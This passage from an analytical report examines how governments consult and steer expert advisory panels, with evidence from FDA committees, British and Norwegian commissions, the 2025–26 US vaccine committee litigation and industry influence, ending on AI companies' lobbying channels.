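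It is not clear that the FDA has avoided them. Lavertu and Weimer found that the agency was more likely to consult a committee when a product was new, when the political stakes were high or when it lacked its own expertise. But if the FDA had dropped only the easy cases, its agreement with committees should have fallen as referrals did, and it did not. Forrest and colleagues raise the possibility that the agency was limiting outside scrutiny on purpose.

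More innocent explanations are that meetings take months to prepare and that the FDA now employs experts it lacked when it began consulting outsiders in the 1960s. The pandemic cannot explain much, because most of the fall came before 2020 and online meetings are easier to arrange. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, also convened its evidence committee less often after 2012, once or twice a year instead of four to six times. It did not convene the committee on the new Alzheimer's drugs, perhaps its most controversial coverage decision of the decade. A shortage of staff is another possible reason for fewer meetings, but Sean Tunis, a former official at both the FDA and Medicare, doubted it in Medicare's case.

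The FDA appears to have avoided consulting its advisers at least once. In 2021 it asked its vaccine committee about a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine for the general population, and the committee declined to endorse it. A few months later the agency authorised the dose without asking again. Daval and colleagues' figures on drugs exclude this episode because they do not cover the vaccine committee. Even if they did, an agreement rate would not count the later authorisation, because the committee did not meet to consider it.

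The committees could have directly affected at most three of the 50 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2021. This count omits the drugs that the FDA refused, some of which the committees may have helped to stop. Companies may still design better trials because they might have to face a committee, but that incentive weakens as referrals become less likely.

### The approval of aducanumab

In November 2020 an FDA committee met to discuss aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug's two large trials had conflicting results. The FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat the more favourable trial, Study 302, as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

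The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 without consulting the committee again. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an indirect sign of benefit while it runs further trials. Unusually, the agency published a response to the committee's objections. Tunis said at the symposium reported by AJMC that officials knew the evidence was limited but gave great weight to patients' need, since no new drug for the disease had appeared in 17 years. On this account, the committee had voted on what a trial showed, while the FDA had to answer a partly different question, which was how much uncertainty was acceptable for people with few alternatives.

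That defence is less convincing because the review was unusual. A congressional inquiry called the approval process "atypical" and found that FDA staff had collaborated inappropriately with Biogen, according to Forrest and colleagues. Medicare then limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen eventually withdrew it.

The committee failed to influence the approval. It may have had more effect on later events, because doctors, journalists and members of Congress could all cite a public vote in which no expert had supported the drug. Critics would have had much less evidence to use if the panel had been confidential. It is hard to say how much the vote mattered to Medicare, because Medicare applies its own standard and already had the trial results.

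An agreement rate gives every decision equal weight, including routine approvals that nobody disputed. Aducanumab counts as one disagreement, the same as the FDA's 2013 approval of a long-acting form of the painkiller hydrocodone, which a committee had opposed by 11 votes to 2. The FDA approved a new drug against a committee's advice about once a year between 2010 and 2021, but the rate alone cannot show whether these were minor cases or the ones in which independent advice mattered most.

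The FDA openly wants its committees to make its decisions more credible. It has stated in its rules since 1985 that advisers add to the "quality and credibility" of its decision-making, and on its website it welcomes media attention to the meetings as a way to reassure the public. It has also cited favourable votes in public, for example when it authorised Covid-19 vaccines for children. Using committees for legitimation in this way means that the agency can lose credibility when it ignores them, and the loss can be large, as it was with aducanumab. To avoid such a loss, an agency might follow its advisers more closely, consult them less often or choose different ones.

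An FDA panel meeting in July 2026 illustrates the last possibility. The agency was considering wider access to several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel included experts who promote these products (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). It narrowly recommended broader use of four of them, although *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) found little substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. If the FDA follows this recommendation, a researcher counting votes will record the case as agreement between the agency and its panel.

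### What British committee members report

Members of a panel can see some things that a count of votes cannot, such as whether officials press them towards a conclusion. *Politicians in white coats?* (2018) draws on a 2015 survey of 338 members of 46 scientific advisory committees in Britain. It tests three accounts of what such committees do:

- they give scientific advice and leave the policy to others;
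- they negotiate policy, tempering the science with political concerns;
- they legitimise policies that the government has already chosen.

The three accounts imply different answers about who sets a committee's agenda, how members deliberate and how their work affects policy. The members' answers fitted the first account best. Most committees could apparently give advice without having to anticipate what ministers would accept, and members rarely saw officials steering them towards a politically convenient conclusion.

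The survey is valuable because it covers many committees, including quiet ones that no journalist or historian would write about. It is good evidence that British officials do not routinely pressure scientists during meetings, but weaker evidence about legitimation, which requires no such pressure. In the X-ray example, a radiologist could truthfully report that nobody had interfered with the panel's discussions, although the minister had settled the main question before the panel first met.

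Members also have reason to judge themselves kindly, since few scientists would like to say that they had spent years endorsing decisions already made. Those who felt used may have resigned before anyone surveyed them. A minister who appoints people with congenial views will not need to steer them, so they will report no steering. To check the members' answers, a researcher would have to compare them with the officials' correspondence, or ask former members and rejected candidates the same questions.

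Close agreement between advice and policy can have more than one explanation, as Britain's response to the pandemic shows. *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* compares minutes and papers from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main source of scientific advice in a crisis, with what ministers did, and reports that the two were highly consistent. Ministers may have followed the science, but they also ignored or excluded many other sources, and the advisers who stayed close to them were those willing to follow the government's informal rules. The advice may therefore have influenced decisions, but within limits the government had set by choosing whom to hear.

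### Commissions and white papers

Temporary commissions rarely answer yes-or-no questions, so evidence about them comes mainly from case studies. In a 2015 article, Alistair Hunter and Christina Boswell compared British commissions on migrant integration and asked whether each served to solve a problem, lend authority or back a position. Their case studies, like Boswell's earlier work on immigration, help explain how legitimation works but are less useful for estimating how often it happens.

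Christensen objects more broadly to sorting panels by purpose. Scholars have found it very difficult to tell the different uses apart in practice, and a government's motive does not determine how much influence a panel has. A minister may appoint a commission only to look busy, but its report may still give the opposition, the press and the minister's own officials a proposal to rally around. That commission would have had influence despite the minister's motive. Christensen therefore prefers to measure influence directly and treat the government's motives as a possible explanation for it.

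Norway is a good place to trace panels' influence on policy, because its governments routinely appoint commissions and set out many policies in white papers, which are formal statements to parliament. Steiner-Khamsi, Karseth and Baek used citations to trace which evidence from commission reports influenced white papers on education. Christensen and Hesstvedt counted how often white papers cited the reports of more than 600 commissions.

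Citation counts can show which kinds of commission governments pay attention to. With hundreds of reports, a few misleading citations will matter little, but a systematic bias would matter more. A ministry can easily cite a commission whose members and mandate it chose to suit its plans, and it may prefer not to mention a report that forced it to change course. The most-cited commissions could then include some of the least influential.

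## How do ministers and civil servants steer the panels they appoint?

British committee members rarely saw officials push them towards a convenient conclusion, but a sponsor can do most of its steering before a panel first meets. The fullest evidence comes from Norway, where Hesstvedt and Christensen interviewed 11 academics and 15 civil servants about the temporary commissions they had set up or served on. They then collected data on 413 commissions that reported between 1990 and 2018 and had at least one academic member. In their account, a commission answers to both ministers and civil servants, and the civil servants want to protect their ministry's established policy.

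Ministers shaped commissions in advance and then left them alone, while civil servants helped to shape them and also steered the work as it went on. None of the civil servants could recall a minister intervening while a commission was at work. Hesstvedt and Christensen attribute the difference to the risk of exposure. An academic whose career does not depend on the government can tell the press about a meddling minister, whereas an official can present the same pressure as technical advice.

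| Instrument, in order of use | Who mostly uses it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | Ministers and civil servants | The final text, but not the drafts |
| Choice of chair and members | Ministers and civil servants | Who got a seat, but not whom the sponsor rejected |
| Staffing of the secretariat | Civil servants | The names of the staff, if the report lists them |
| Officials as members | Civil servants | Their posts, but not on whose behalf they speak |
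| Editing of drafts | Civil servants | Almost nothing |
| Dismissal | Ministers | The dismissal and the official reason |
| Replacement of the whole panel | Ministers | The new members and their records |

### Setting the question

Norwegian civil servants write the first draft of a commission's terms of reference. Ministers then discuss it, often at the cabinet's informal weekly lunch. One official said the finance ministry believes that the questions determine the answers. Another, from the health ministry, described a commission asked to assess whether a programme should continue. Its terms listed the alternatives to consider, and the official said "it was pretty explicit that we were supposed to propose cuts".

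Opposition parties also try to shape a panel's terms of reference. Forum and Hesstvedt (2025), in *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, describe a dispute over a commission on the future of the Norwegian economy. The Green Party wanted the commission's terms to cover oil investment and climate change. It walked out of budget talks over the issue, nearly bringing down the government, and supported the budget only after ministers promised to change them.

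A sponsor can also change the terms of an existing panel. The Defense Advisory Committee on Women in the Services has advised the Pentagon since 1951, and for decades it could take up any matter concerning women in the armed forces. In February 2002, under President George W. Bush, the department let the committee's charter lapse. According to Feinstein and Hemel, the committee it set up under the same name a month later had at most 15 members instead of about 35, had six support staff instead of 30, and could advise only on matters that officials specified. These changes removed most of the committee's capacity to raise unwelcome subjects.

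A sponsor may set narrow terms of reference for practical reasons, since a commission with an unlimited remit may never finish. The terms are a stronger sign of control if they leave out an option that the sponsor dislikes and that specialists in the field consider serious.

### Choosing the chair and members

In Norway, civil servants usually draw up the first list of names. They look for academic merit and must balance gender and region, but several people told Hesstvedt and Christensen that they also consider whether an outsider shares the ministry's views. A researcher said that the finance ministry cared particularly about who would chair the panel. Ministers then add their own names to the list. One minister wanted people connected to the Progress Party to calm tensions within the party.

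Hesstvedt and Christensen gauged how common political selection was by counting academics who had served on more than one commission, but always under left-leaning governments or always under centre-right ones. The average commission had 2.55 academics, of whom 0.57, or more than a fifth, fitted this description.

That figure probably overstates political selection, because some of these patterns would arise by chance. If each political bloc appointed half of all commissions and ignored politics when picking academics, half of the academics who served exactly twice would still have served under only one bloc, as would a quarter of those who served three times. An expert whose appointments all fall within a few years may also have had only one government to serve under. Even at face value, the figure suggests that many commissions had no such academics.

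In a conference draft, Forum and Hesstvedt use a more direct measure. They matched more than 15,000 commission members with lists of everyone who stood in a Norwegian local or national election between 1972 and 2023, and with records of government posts. A quarter of the members had a party tie. Earlier research had found few politicians on commissions because it recorded only members' current jobs, so it counted a professor who had once stood for parliament only as a professor.

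Governments favoured their own side when appointing commission members, even though members with ties to governing parties were about as common over the whole period as members with ties to the opposition. Forum and Hesstvedt followed seven parties across 1,639 commissions and compared how a party's appointments changed when it entered government with how other parties' appointments changed over the same time. Entering government made a party's members more likely to receive seats. The effect was larger on commissions appointed soon after a new cabinet took office, and for parties with stronger ideological views.

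A party's presence on the panels also rose and fell with its share of seats in parliament. Norway often has minority governments, which need opposition votes to pass their proposals, so many of these appointments may help prepare a compromise rather than secure control. A party tie also doesn't prove loyalty, because someone who once stood for a local council may have lost interest in politics.

### The political lean of US committees

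To find out whether US federal advisory committees are as fairly balanced as the law requires, Feinstein and Hemel randomly sampled 2,500 of the 334,248 people who served on them between fiscal years 1997 and 2017.

They estimated each person's politics from donations, using a database that scores political donors from about −2 (most liberal) to about 2 (most conservative). Donors who give to similar candidates get similar scores, and only people who have given to at least two recipients are scored. The scores predict donors' answers to survey questions on subjects such as abortion and the environment fairly well, and they change little over a person's life.

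Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. Moving from a president with Barack Obama's voting record to one with George W. Bush's was associated with a 0.61-point shift in new members' ideology scores. That is nearly the distance between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. The politics of Congress made no comparable difference, even for committees Congress had created. The balance rule evidently did not stop presidents from choosing advisers who shared their politics.

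However, only 1,081 of the 2,500 people had a score. The other 57 per cent had not given enough money to appear in the database, and they may be less partisan. If their politics did not change from one president to the next, the average shift across all members would be 0.43 × 0.61, or about 0.26 points, less than half the published figure. Donors made up 71 per cent of sampled advisers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, but only 22 per cent at the Department of Transportation.

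Scientists may be more willing to serve a president they voted for, which could explain some of the shift. Members' political leanings also do not determine what a committee will recommend. Under George W. Bush, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had more conservative new members than before, but it still joined the agency's staff in calling for stricter limits on fine particles and ozone. The agency's head, Stephen Johnson, rejected the advice both times.

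### Outside advisers against inside ones

An administration can ignore advisers it disagrees with, but it still has a reason to want sympathetic ones. Feinstein and Hemel argue that political appointees use committees as a counterweight to their own civil servants. A committee can supply facts, arguments and sometimes a finished policy.

To test this, they compared estimates of civil servants' politics, taken from a survey of senior officials in 2007 and 2008, with the activity of committees on national policy questions in 16 departments and agencies. The Department of Defense had the most conservative staff and the EPA the most liberal. Agencies with liberal staff held about 14 more committee meetings a year under a Republican president than under a Democrat, while those with conservative staff held about seven fewer. The average was 24 meetings a year. Figures for new committees and for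 spending showed the same pattern, but some of those differences could be due to chance.

Other explanations had less support. Agencies did not consistently use committees more after criticism from auditors or leading newspapers, as they might if they wanted to repair their reputations. They also did not turn to committees when their budgets shrank.

These results seem to conflict with Doherty's finding that disagreement between agency heads and career officials mostly did not predict new committees. But Doherty counted technical committees, whereas Feinstein and Hemel counted policy committees. Agency heads may create technical committees because their staff lack knowledge, and policy committees because they do not trust their staff's advice.

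Feinstein and Hemel add four case studies, one from each of four presidencies.

| Committee | What the political appointees did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the armed services, under Clinton | Followed its advice to let women fly combat aircraft, which the head of the Air Force opposed | Policy changed within days |
| Childhood lead poisoning, under George W. Bush | Rejected three experts whom agency officials had proposed, and chose others | Committee advised against a stricter limit |
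| Family detention centres for migrants, under Obama | Appointed 14 members, none with a visible Republican connection | Officials obstructed it, and the next administration ignored its report |
| Clean air, under Trump's first administration | Replaced most members and dissolved a supporting panel | Unresolved when the study appeared in 2020 |

The lead committee is the clearest example of steering by appointment. In 2002 a senior scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expected it to recommend lowering the threshold for action on lead in children's blood from 10 micrograms per decilitre. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, rejected the CDC's three nominees, one of whom had recently published evidence of harm below 5 micrograms. His own choices included a paediatrician who had testified for manufacturers in lawsuits over lead paint. In 2005 the committee acknowledged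 harm below 10 micrograms but advised against changing the threshold, partly because nobody had shown that action at lower levels would work. After Thompson's appointees had left, a later committee recommended a threshold of 5 micrograms, which the government adopted in 2012.

It is less certain that the Pentagon committee changed anything. The defence secretary, Les Aspin, had criticised the exclusion of women from combat while in Congress, and may have needed the committee's support more than its advice. The clean air case shows that hand-picked members do not always do what the officials who chose them want. The new committee criticised the staff's assessment of fine particles, as the administration might have hoped. But it also asked the EPA's head, Andrew Wheeler, to bring back the specialist panel he had just dissolved or appoint a similar one, and he refused.

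Feinstein and Hemel chose the four cases for their variety, so the cases cannot show how often the tactic succeeds. The tactic can also end with the appointee agreeing with the staff. In 2001 Christine Todd Whitman, Bush's first head of the EPA, suspended a limit on arsenic in drinking water because she doubted that staff had properly considered its costs. An advisory group found the staff's cost estimate credible, and she adopted the limit the staff had proposed.

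### Writing, watching and editing

Civil servants can also steer a panel after it starts work, for example by controlling its information. A member of the committee on family detention reported that immigration officials had tried to rule some topics out of discussion and had restricted access to documents. The members relied instead on court filings, outside organisations and their own experience. Their report still recommended ending family detention except in rare cases, but the obstruction may have made the report easier to dismiss.

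Norwegian officials had a more reliable way to steer commissions through their secretariats, because the ministry chooses the staff who do much of the writing. In Hesstvedt and Christensen's data, 63 per cent of secretaries were ministry civil servants and only 6 per cent were academics. The average commission had 3.5 secretaries, and about half of them (1.72) came from the ministry that had appointed it.

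Academics told the interviewers that they valued these officials' knowledge. Some also said that secretaries pressed for particular recommendations. One researcher found that the secretariat had rewritten a chapter between meetings, deleting points the members had agreed on and adding new ones, and wondered, "Who had really decided this?" Another, who chaired a commission for the finance ministry, told the secretaries to take instructions from the chair, not the ministry, and later said they were furious.

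Officials also sit as members. Ministry civil servants held 10 per cent of seats, and commissions had an average of 0.53 senior officials each. Several academics found it hard to tell whether such a member was giving a personal opinion or the ministry's. One said that the ministry's member "was there to keep watch". In the finance ministry, if the secretaries thought that a commission was going wrong, they told the ministry's representative, who could speak and make proposals at its meetings.

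The finance ministry used all these instruments more than other ministries did. Its commissions had more secretaries from the ministry and more senior officials as members. They also had more members who had served under only one political bloc, once Hesstvedt and Christensen adjusted for the number of academics. The culture ministry generally used the instruments least. Finance matters more to politicians, and the finance ministry is also Norway's most powerful, with many economists of its own. Because finance's political importance and the ministry's power go together, it is impossible to tell from the data which explains the control.

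These numbers show who had the opportunity to steer, and the interviews show that some people used it. Hesstvedt and Christensen did not test how much this changed the reports. An official who tells a commission that its proposal would be impossible to administer may be protecting the ministry's policy or giving accurate advice. A better test would compare successive drafts, or check whether commissions with outside secretaries depart further from the ministry's earlier position than those with ministry staff.

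The Norwegian academics describe more interference than the British scientists did in the 2015 survey. This may be partly because Norwegian commissions often draft policies that their ministries will have to carry out, while many British scientific committees answer narrower questions. The Norwegian interviews covered only 11 academics, too few to show how common their complaints are.

### Dismissing an adviser

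Dismissing an adviser is the most visible way to steer a panel, and it can harm a minister more than the advice would have. Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises the government on how strictly the law should treat each drug. In October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed its chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt. Nutt had argued in a published lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs, and had criticised the government for tightening the law on cannabis against the council's advice. Johnson defended the dismissal by saying that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy.

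This has some merit, since a minister needs to be able to talk frankly with advisers. But Nutt had not leaked anything, and the dispute was about subjects the council was there to advise on. Several other members resigned. In 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers, and in 2011 the Home Office and the council agreed a working protocol. Under these documents, advisers remained free to publish and to disagree with policy in public, and ministers were expected to give their reasons when they rejected advice.

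The new rules did not settle who could join, and ministers attract less attention by keeping a critic off a panel than by dismissing one. Alex Stevens, a criminologist on the council, resigned in 2019 over what he described as political vetting. By his account, ministers had rejected a suitable candidate after officials found social media posts criticising the government's drugs policy. Stevens was a party to the dispute, but his account fits the Norwegian pattern.

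### Replacing a whole panel

Robert F. Kennedy Jr's dismissal of the US vaccine committee went much further. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends to the CDC who should receive which vaccines, and insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to patients. Its members therefore have more power than most advisers. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued Kennedy, and the federal judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, set out what had happened:

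- On 27 May 2025 Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. Nobody consulted the committee.
- On 9 June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members, in what the health department called a step to restore public trust in vaccines. The first replacements followed two days later.
- Kennedy also removed representatives of medical associations from the working groups that review evidence and draft recommendations, on the grounds that they were "special interest groups".
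- Between June and December the new committee voted to remove the preservative thimerosal from flu vaccines and to make Covid-19 vaccination a matter of individual choice. By 8 votes to 3 it also ended the general recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B if their mothers test negative.
- On 5 January 2026, after an order from President Trump, the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. It acted on recommendations from the heads of three other health agencies and again did not ask the committee.

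By January Kennedy had chosen every member of the new committee, so it is odd that the department bypassed them if the committee's purpose was to endorse his policies. But even a sympathetic panel takes time to meet and vote, and three members had just opposed the change on hepatitis B.

The medical groups argued that Kennedy had skipped the committee's usual vetting to install people who shared his hostility to vaccines. The government replied that the new committee was fairly balanced because its members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research fields. It also argued that the groups had no standing to sue.

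On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that the groups were likely to win. US law requires a committee to be balanced in the functions it performs as well as in points of view, and this committee's function is to advise on vaccines. Murphy accepted that agencies may strike a balance in many ways and that many of the new members were experts in their own fields. But he found that only six of the 15 members at the time had any meaningful experience with vaccines, even on "the most generous reading". Those who appeared to have none included a psychiatrist and an emergency physician. He assumed that the two newest members were qualified and did not examine them.

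The government lost partly because of its own charter for the committee, which requires members to know about immunisation or to have worked on the use, testing or safety of vaccines. The department had revised the charter in December 2025, and Kennedy had signed it, but Murphy found no change that affected the case. But a department that writes its committee's charter can also loosen these requirements. If it did, the legal duty of balance would remain, but a judge would have fewer written criteria for deciding whether the committee met it.

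Murphy's order blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees, suspended the new childhood schedule and set aside the committee's votes. It did not cover the May 2025 directive, because later decisions might already have superseded that directive. The order is preliminary, so it holds only while the case continues.

The government appealed only one part of the order, the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer, Matthew Zorn, argued that the order had stopped the committee from working at all. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the committee no longer had enough members to vote, and that Kennedy could not safely appoint more because the court might block them too. Andrew Pincus, for the medical groups, said the order protected public health. Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*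 reports that the groups had earlier accused the department of stalling for months and then asking for a faster appeal, a request they called a "red herring".

The judges seemed more troubled by Murphy's remedy than by his view of the committee. The chief judge, David Barron, said that the order did not explain why the law allowed a court to block the appointees, or what harm blocking them would prevent. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one judge could not tell what authority the order rested on. The appeals court could therefore restore Kennedy's appointees without deciding whether they made a balanced committee. It appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

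Zorn's point about paralysis has some merit. By the time of the hearing, the committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings, and Raymond expected it to cancel a third later in October. But Kennedy could still choose successors to the 13 people the court could keep off the committee. Murphy objected mainly to members without experience of vaccines, so Kennedy could have reduced the legal risk by appointing specialists.

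## How does industry gain influence over expert advice?

When Kennedy removed the medical associations from the vaccine committee's working groups, he called them "special interest groups". Critics can easily make this charge against almost any adviser, since people who know an industry well have often worked for or with it, but proving it is much harder.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that scholars have often been careless with evidence of capture. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote a letter advising a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because he expected the commission to adopt "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it is only one lawyer's prediction and does not show what the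 commission later did.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- a benchmark for the public interest, stated clearly enough that others can dispute it;
- a shift in policy away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wants;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The hardest part of showing capture is choosing a benchmark for the public interest. Engstrom (2013) pointed out that every claim of capture rests on some idea of the public interest and on a difficult judgement about what would otherwise have happened. In the online magazine ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking for the public interest in statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works fairly well for medicines, because the law requires them to be safe and effective. It works less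 well for much of AI policy, where legislators have often set no standard yet, and it fails if the industry shaped the statute itself.

A company employee's seat on a panel shows that the company had an opportunity to influence the advice, and perhaps a motive, but it meets none of these conditions. Even if the panel then recommends what the company wanted, the recommendation may be right. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, lists innocent explanations for such agreement, including that the industry and the public wanted the same thing.

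In the invented X-ray example, suppose the law says that the software must miss no more tumours than doctors do. If the panel recommended ending the checks while the software still missed more, its advice would have moved away from the benchmark. An investigator would still have to find out why, because the ministry might have pressed for the change to save money, which would be sponsor control rather than capture. Letters in which the companies threatened to withhold their error rates unless the checks ended would be much better evidence of capture.

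Companies seldom leave such letters where others can find them, so a panel may be captured even if nobody can prove it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. They chose it because they think false accusations are currently more common.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or start again. The same distinction makes sense for advice, since a panel that leans somewhat towards an industry may still catch mistakes that nobody else would.

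### Six routes to a panel

Companies can influence a panel's advice in at least six ways, most of which do not require a company employee to attend its meetings.

| Route | How it could change the advice | Could it work on a panel with no company employees? |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the panel | Employees argue for their company's position and can hold up an agreed text | No |
| Members' financial ties | A professor hesitates to harm a company that pays consulting fees | Yes |
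| Control of data and access | The company decides which test results the panel sees | Yes, and perhaps more easily |
| Funding of the research field | Money draws researchers towards some questions, so the panel finds little evidence on others | Yes |
| Future jobs | A member or an official avoids offending a possible employer | Yes |
| Shared outlook | Members come to see the problem as the company sees it, without any payment | Yes |

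A shared outlook between experts and industry is the hardest form of influence to judge. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if companies set out to create it for their own benefit and the public suffered as a result. An economist who distrusts regulation, for example, may have reached that view without industry's help.

### Do financial ties change votes?

Researchers have measured the effect of financial ties better than that of other forms of industry influence, because members of the FDA's drug committees declare their ties and vote in public. In 2005, one committee reviewed three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without ties. Without the tied members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

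That meeting was unusual. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Members and voting consultants declared a tie in 28 per cent of their appearances, but the agency excluded members in only about 1 per cent of cases. Removing everyone with a tie would not have reversed any vote they could analyse. It would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because many votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from a unanimous vote shrinks the margin.

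Lurie and colleagues then compared individual members at meetings that were not unanimous. Those with any tie were about 10 per cent more likely to support the drug. The clearest effect came from ties to the maker's competitors, which should, if anything, make a member less likely to support the drug. Members who work with any drug company may tend to view the whole industry favourably. The FDA may also have already screened out the people with the most serious ties to the maker. In addition, the researchers could test ties to the maker at only 11 meetings, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

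*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The results are odds ratios, which are the odds that a member with a given tie supports the drug divided by the odds for a member without any ties. To make them easier to read, the last column assumes that 60 per cent of members without ties vote in favour.

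| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Would vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| To the drug's maker and its competitors | 1.16 (could be chance) | 64% |
| To the drug's maker alone | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the maker alone | 4.97 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties bias votes and that mixed ties do not. This is plausible because a researcher paid by several rival companies has less to lose by disappointing one of them. But the evidence for a difference between the two groups is thin. Based on the published significance levels, the true odds ratio for mixed ties could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.8, a range that includes the 1.49 found for exclusive ties. The safer conclusion is that exclusive ties are associated with more favourable votes and that the effect of mixed ties is unknown.

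The striking figure for advisory boards probably rests on few people. *The Milbank Quarterly*, which published the study, listed the most common kinds of tie in a press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* The list included consulting, at 34 per cent of ties, and ownership, at 25 per cent, but not advisory boards.

An odds ratio of 1.49 would rarely change a panel's decision. In the example, it raises a member's chance of voting yes by nine percentage points, so one member with industry ties would add less than a tenth of a yes vote on average. Changing the result would take a close vote or several members with ties, as in 2005. This calculation leaves out any votes that a member with ties changes by persuading other members. Lurie and colleagues looked for such an effect and did not find one, though their sample was small.

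The association also does not show that money changed anyone's mind. A company has good reason to hire researchers who already favor its drug and who would have voted for it without being paid. A better test would compare how the same person votes on drugs from companies that pay them and from companies that do not. That would control for a general liking for the industry, but not for a sincere belief in one particular drug.

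### The gastrointestinal committee

A later study, *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021), found no link between ties and votes, but it does not contradict Pham-Kanter. It examined 476 votes at 34 meetings of the committee on gastrointestinal drugs between 1998 and 2018, and only 33 of those votes came from members with a tie to the drug's maker. The odds ratio was 1.18, with a confidence interval of 0.56 to 2.39, so the effect could have been as large as the one Pham-Kanter found, larger, or in the opposite direction.

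Khan and colleagues suggest that stricter rules may have weakened the industry's influence. Members with ties cast about a third of the votes before 2006 and no more than about a tenth afterwards. This drop is good evidence that an agency can reduce ties. But from 2006 onwards no member had a tie to the maker of the drug under review, so the later meetings can't be used to judge how such members vote. Khan and colleagues cite two other studies that found no link between ties and votes, one of the cancer drugs committee from 2000 to 2014 and one of all FDA committees from 2008 to 2014.

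### Patients, consumers and the public

Rules on experts' finances have little effect on other people at the same meeting. Each drug committee normally includes one patient representative and one consumer representative. They seldom take money from companies themselves, but they may help to run a charity that does. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in a group funded by drug companies. At 11 per cent, the money came from the maker of the drug under review.

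These are probably underestimates, because Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as unfunded if they could not find its donors. The representatives often did not mention the groups at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form covers such links in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 per cent of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the links affected votes, and a patient may favour a new drug simply because the existing ones do not work.

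Some members of the public who address the committees also have ties to industry. Lurie and colleagues found that at least 37 per cent of 771 speakers had a financial interest, and that in 47 cases a company had flown a speaker to the meeting. Abola and Prasad found that 30 per cent of the speakers they could identify at cancer drug meetings from 2009 to 2014 had ties to the company seeking approval. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a hearing on a drug from Sprout Pharmaceuticals. Many speakers who urged approval had taken money from the company, for example for travel, or represented groups in a coalition that campaigned for the drug. Even a committee whose members have no industry ties could therefore hear mainly from speakers who do.

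### How AI companies reach policymakers

AI panels rarely vote in public on a company's product, so nobody can repeat these studies on them. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early attempt to map the industry's influence, relied on interviews instead. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations, mostly in the United States, which channels of influence mattered most.

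| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the United States an AI arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Paying for university laboratories, or lending computing power that universities cannot afford |
| Managing information | 9 | OpenAI's release of fewer details about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
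| Status | 7 | Executives' claims that only the engineers who build AI understand its risks |

Influence over the media also came up in seven interviews. Advocacy mostly bypasses panels, since lobbyists can speak to officials directly. The other channels in the table could also work through a panel. For example, if companies have persuaded a ministry that the main question is how to beat China, the ministry may write that question into a panel's terms of reference. If universities depend on companies for computing power, a panel of professors may have few studies to draw on that those companies dislike.

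A former congressional staffer noticed a subtler form of agenda-setting, in which companies steer a discussion towards engineering details. The companies know far more about these details than anyone else present, and groups without engineers drop out of the argument. An expert panel may be especially susceptible to this, because its members like to discuss technical detail.

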